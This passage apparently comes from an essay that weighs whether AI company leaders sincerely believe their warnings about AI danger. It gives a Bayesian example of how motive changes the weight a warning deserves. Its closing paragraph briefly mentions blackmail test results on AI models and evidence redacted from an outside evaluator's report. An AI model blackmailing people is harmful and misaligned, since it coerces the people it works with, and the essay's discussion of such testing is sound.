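The leaders' conduct fits a sincere worry limited by commercial pressure. They have accepted delays of weeks or months, but they have not left the race or given up much revenue that outsiders can measure. Someone who believed both that AI could be catastrophic and that his own company should build it would behave roughly this way. So would someone who had found that moderate caution is good for business. These two people would act the same way until safety became very expensive, so the evidence does more to rule out pure advertising than to tell them apart. The case is also stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI than for the other companies, which have publicly given up less.

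Company leaders' conduct and interests don't determine whether their warnings are true. A tobacco company that announced in 1950 that cigarettes caused cancer would have been right even if its motive was to ruin a rival. Sincere people can also be wrong, as Samuel was when he assured the public that machines posed no threat.

A leader's motive for warning affects how much the warning should count as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real before hearing from any company. If the leaders would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.8 if it weren't, their warnings should raise that estimate only to about 11 per cent. If they would be equally likely to warn either way, it should stay at 10 per cent. Exposing the motive removes the support that the warning seemed to add, but gives no reason to lower the estimate below 10 per cent.

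That figure has to come from other evidence, much of which the companies produce themselves. Outsiders can check the blackmail results by running the same tests on public models, but they can't check the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, so they still have to decide how far to trust the company on it.
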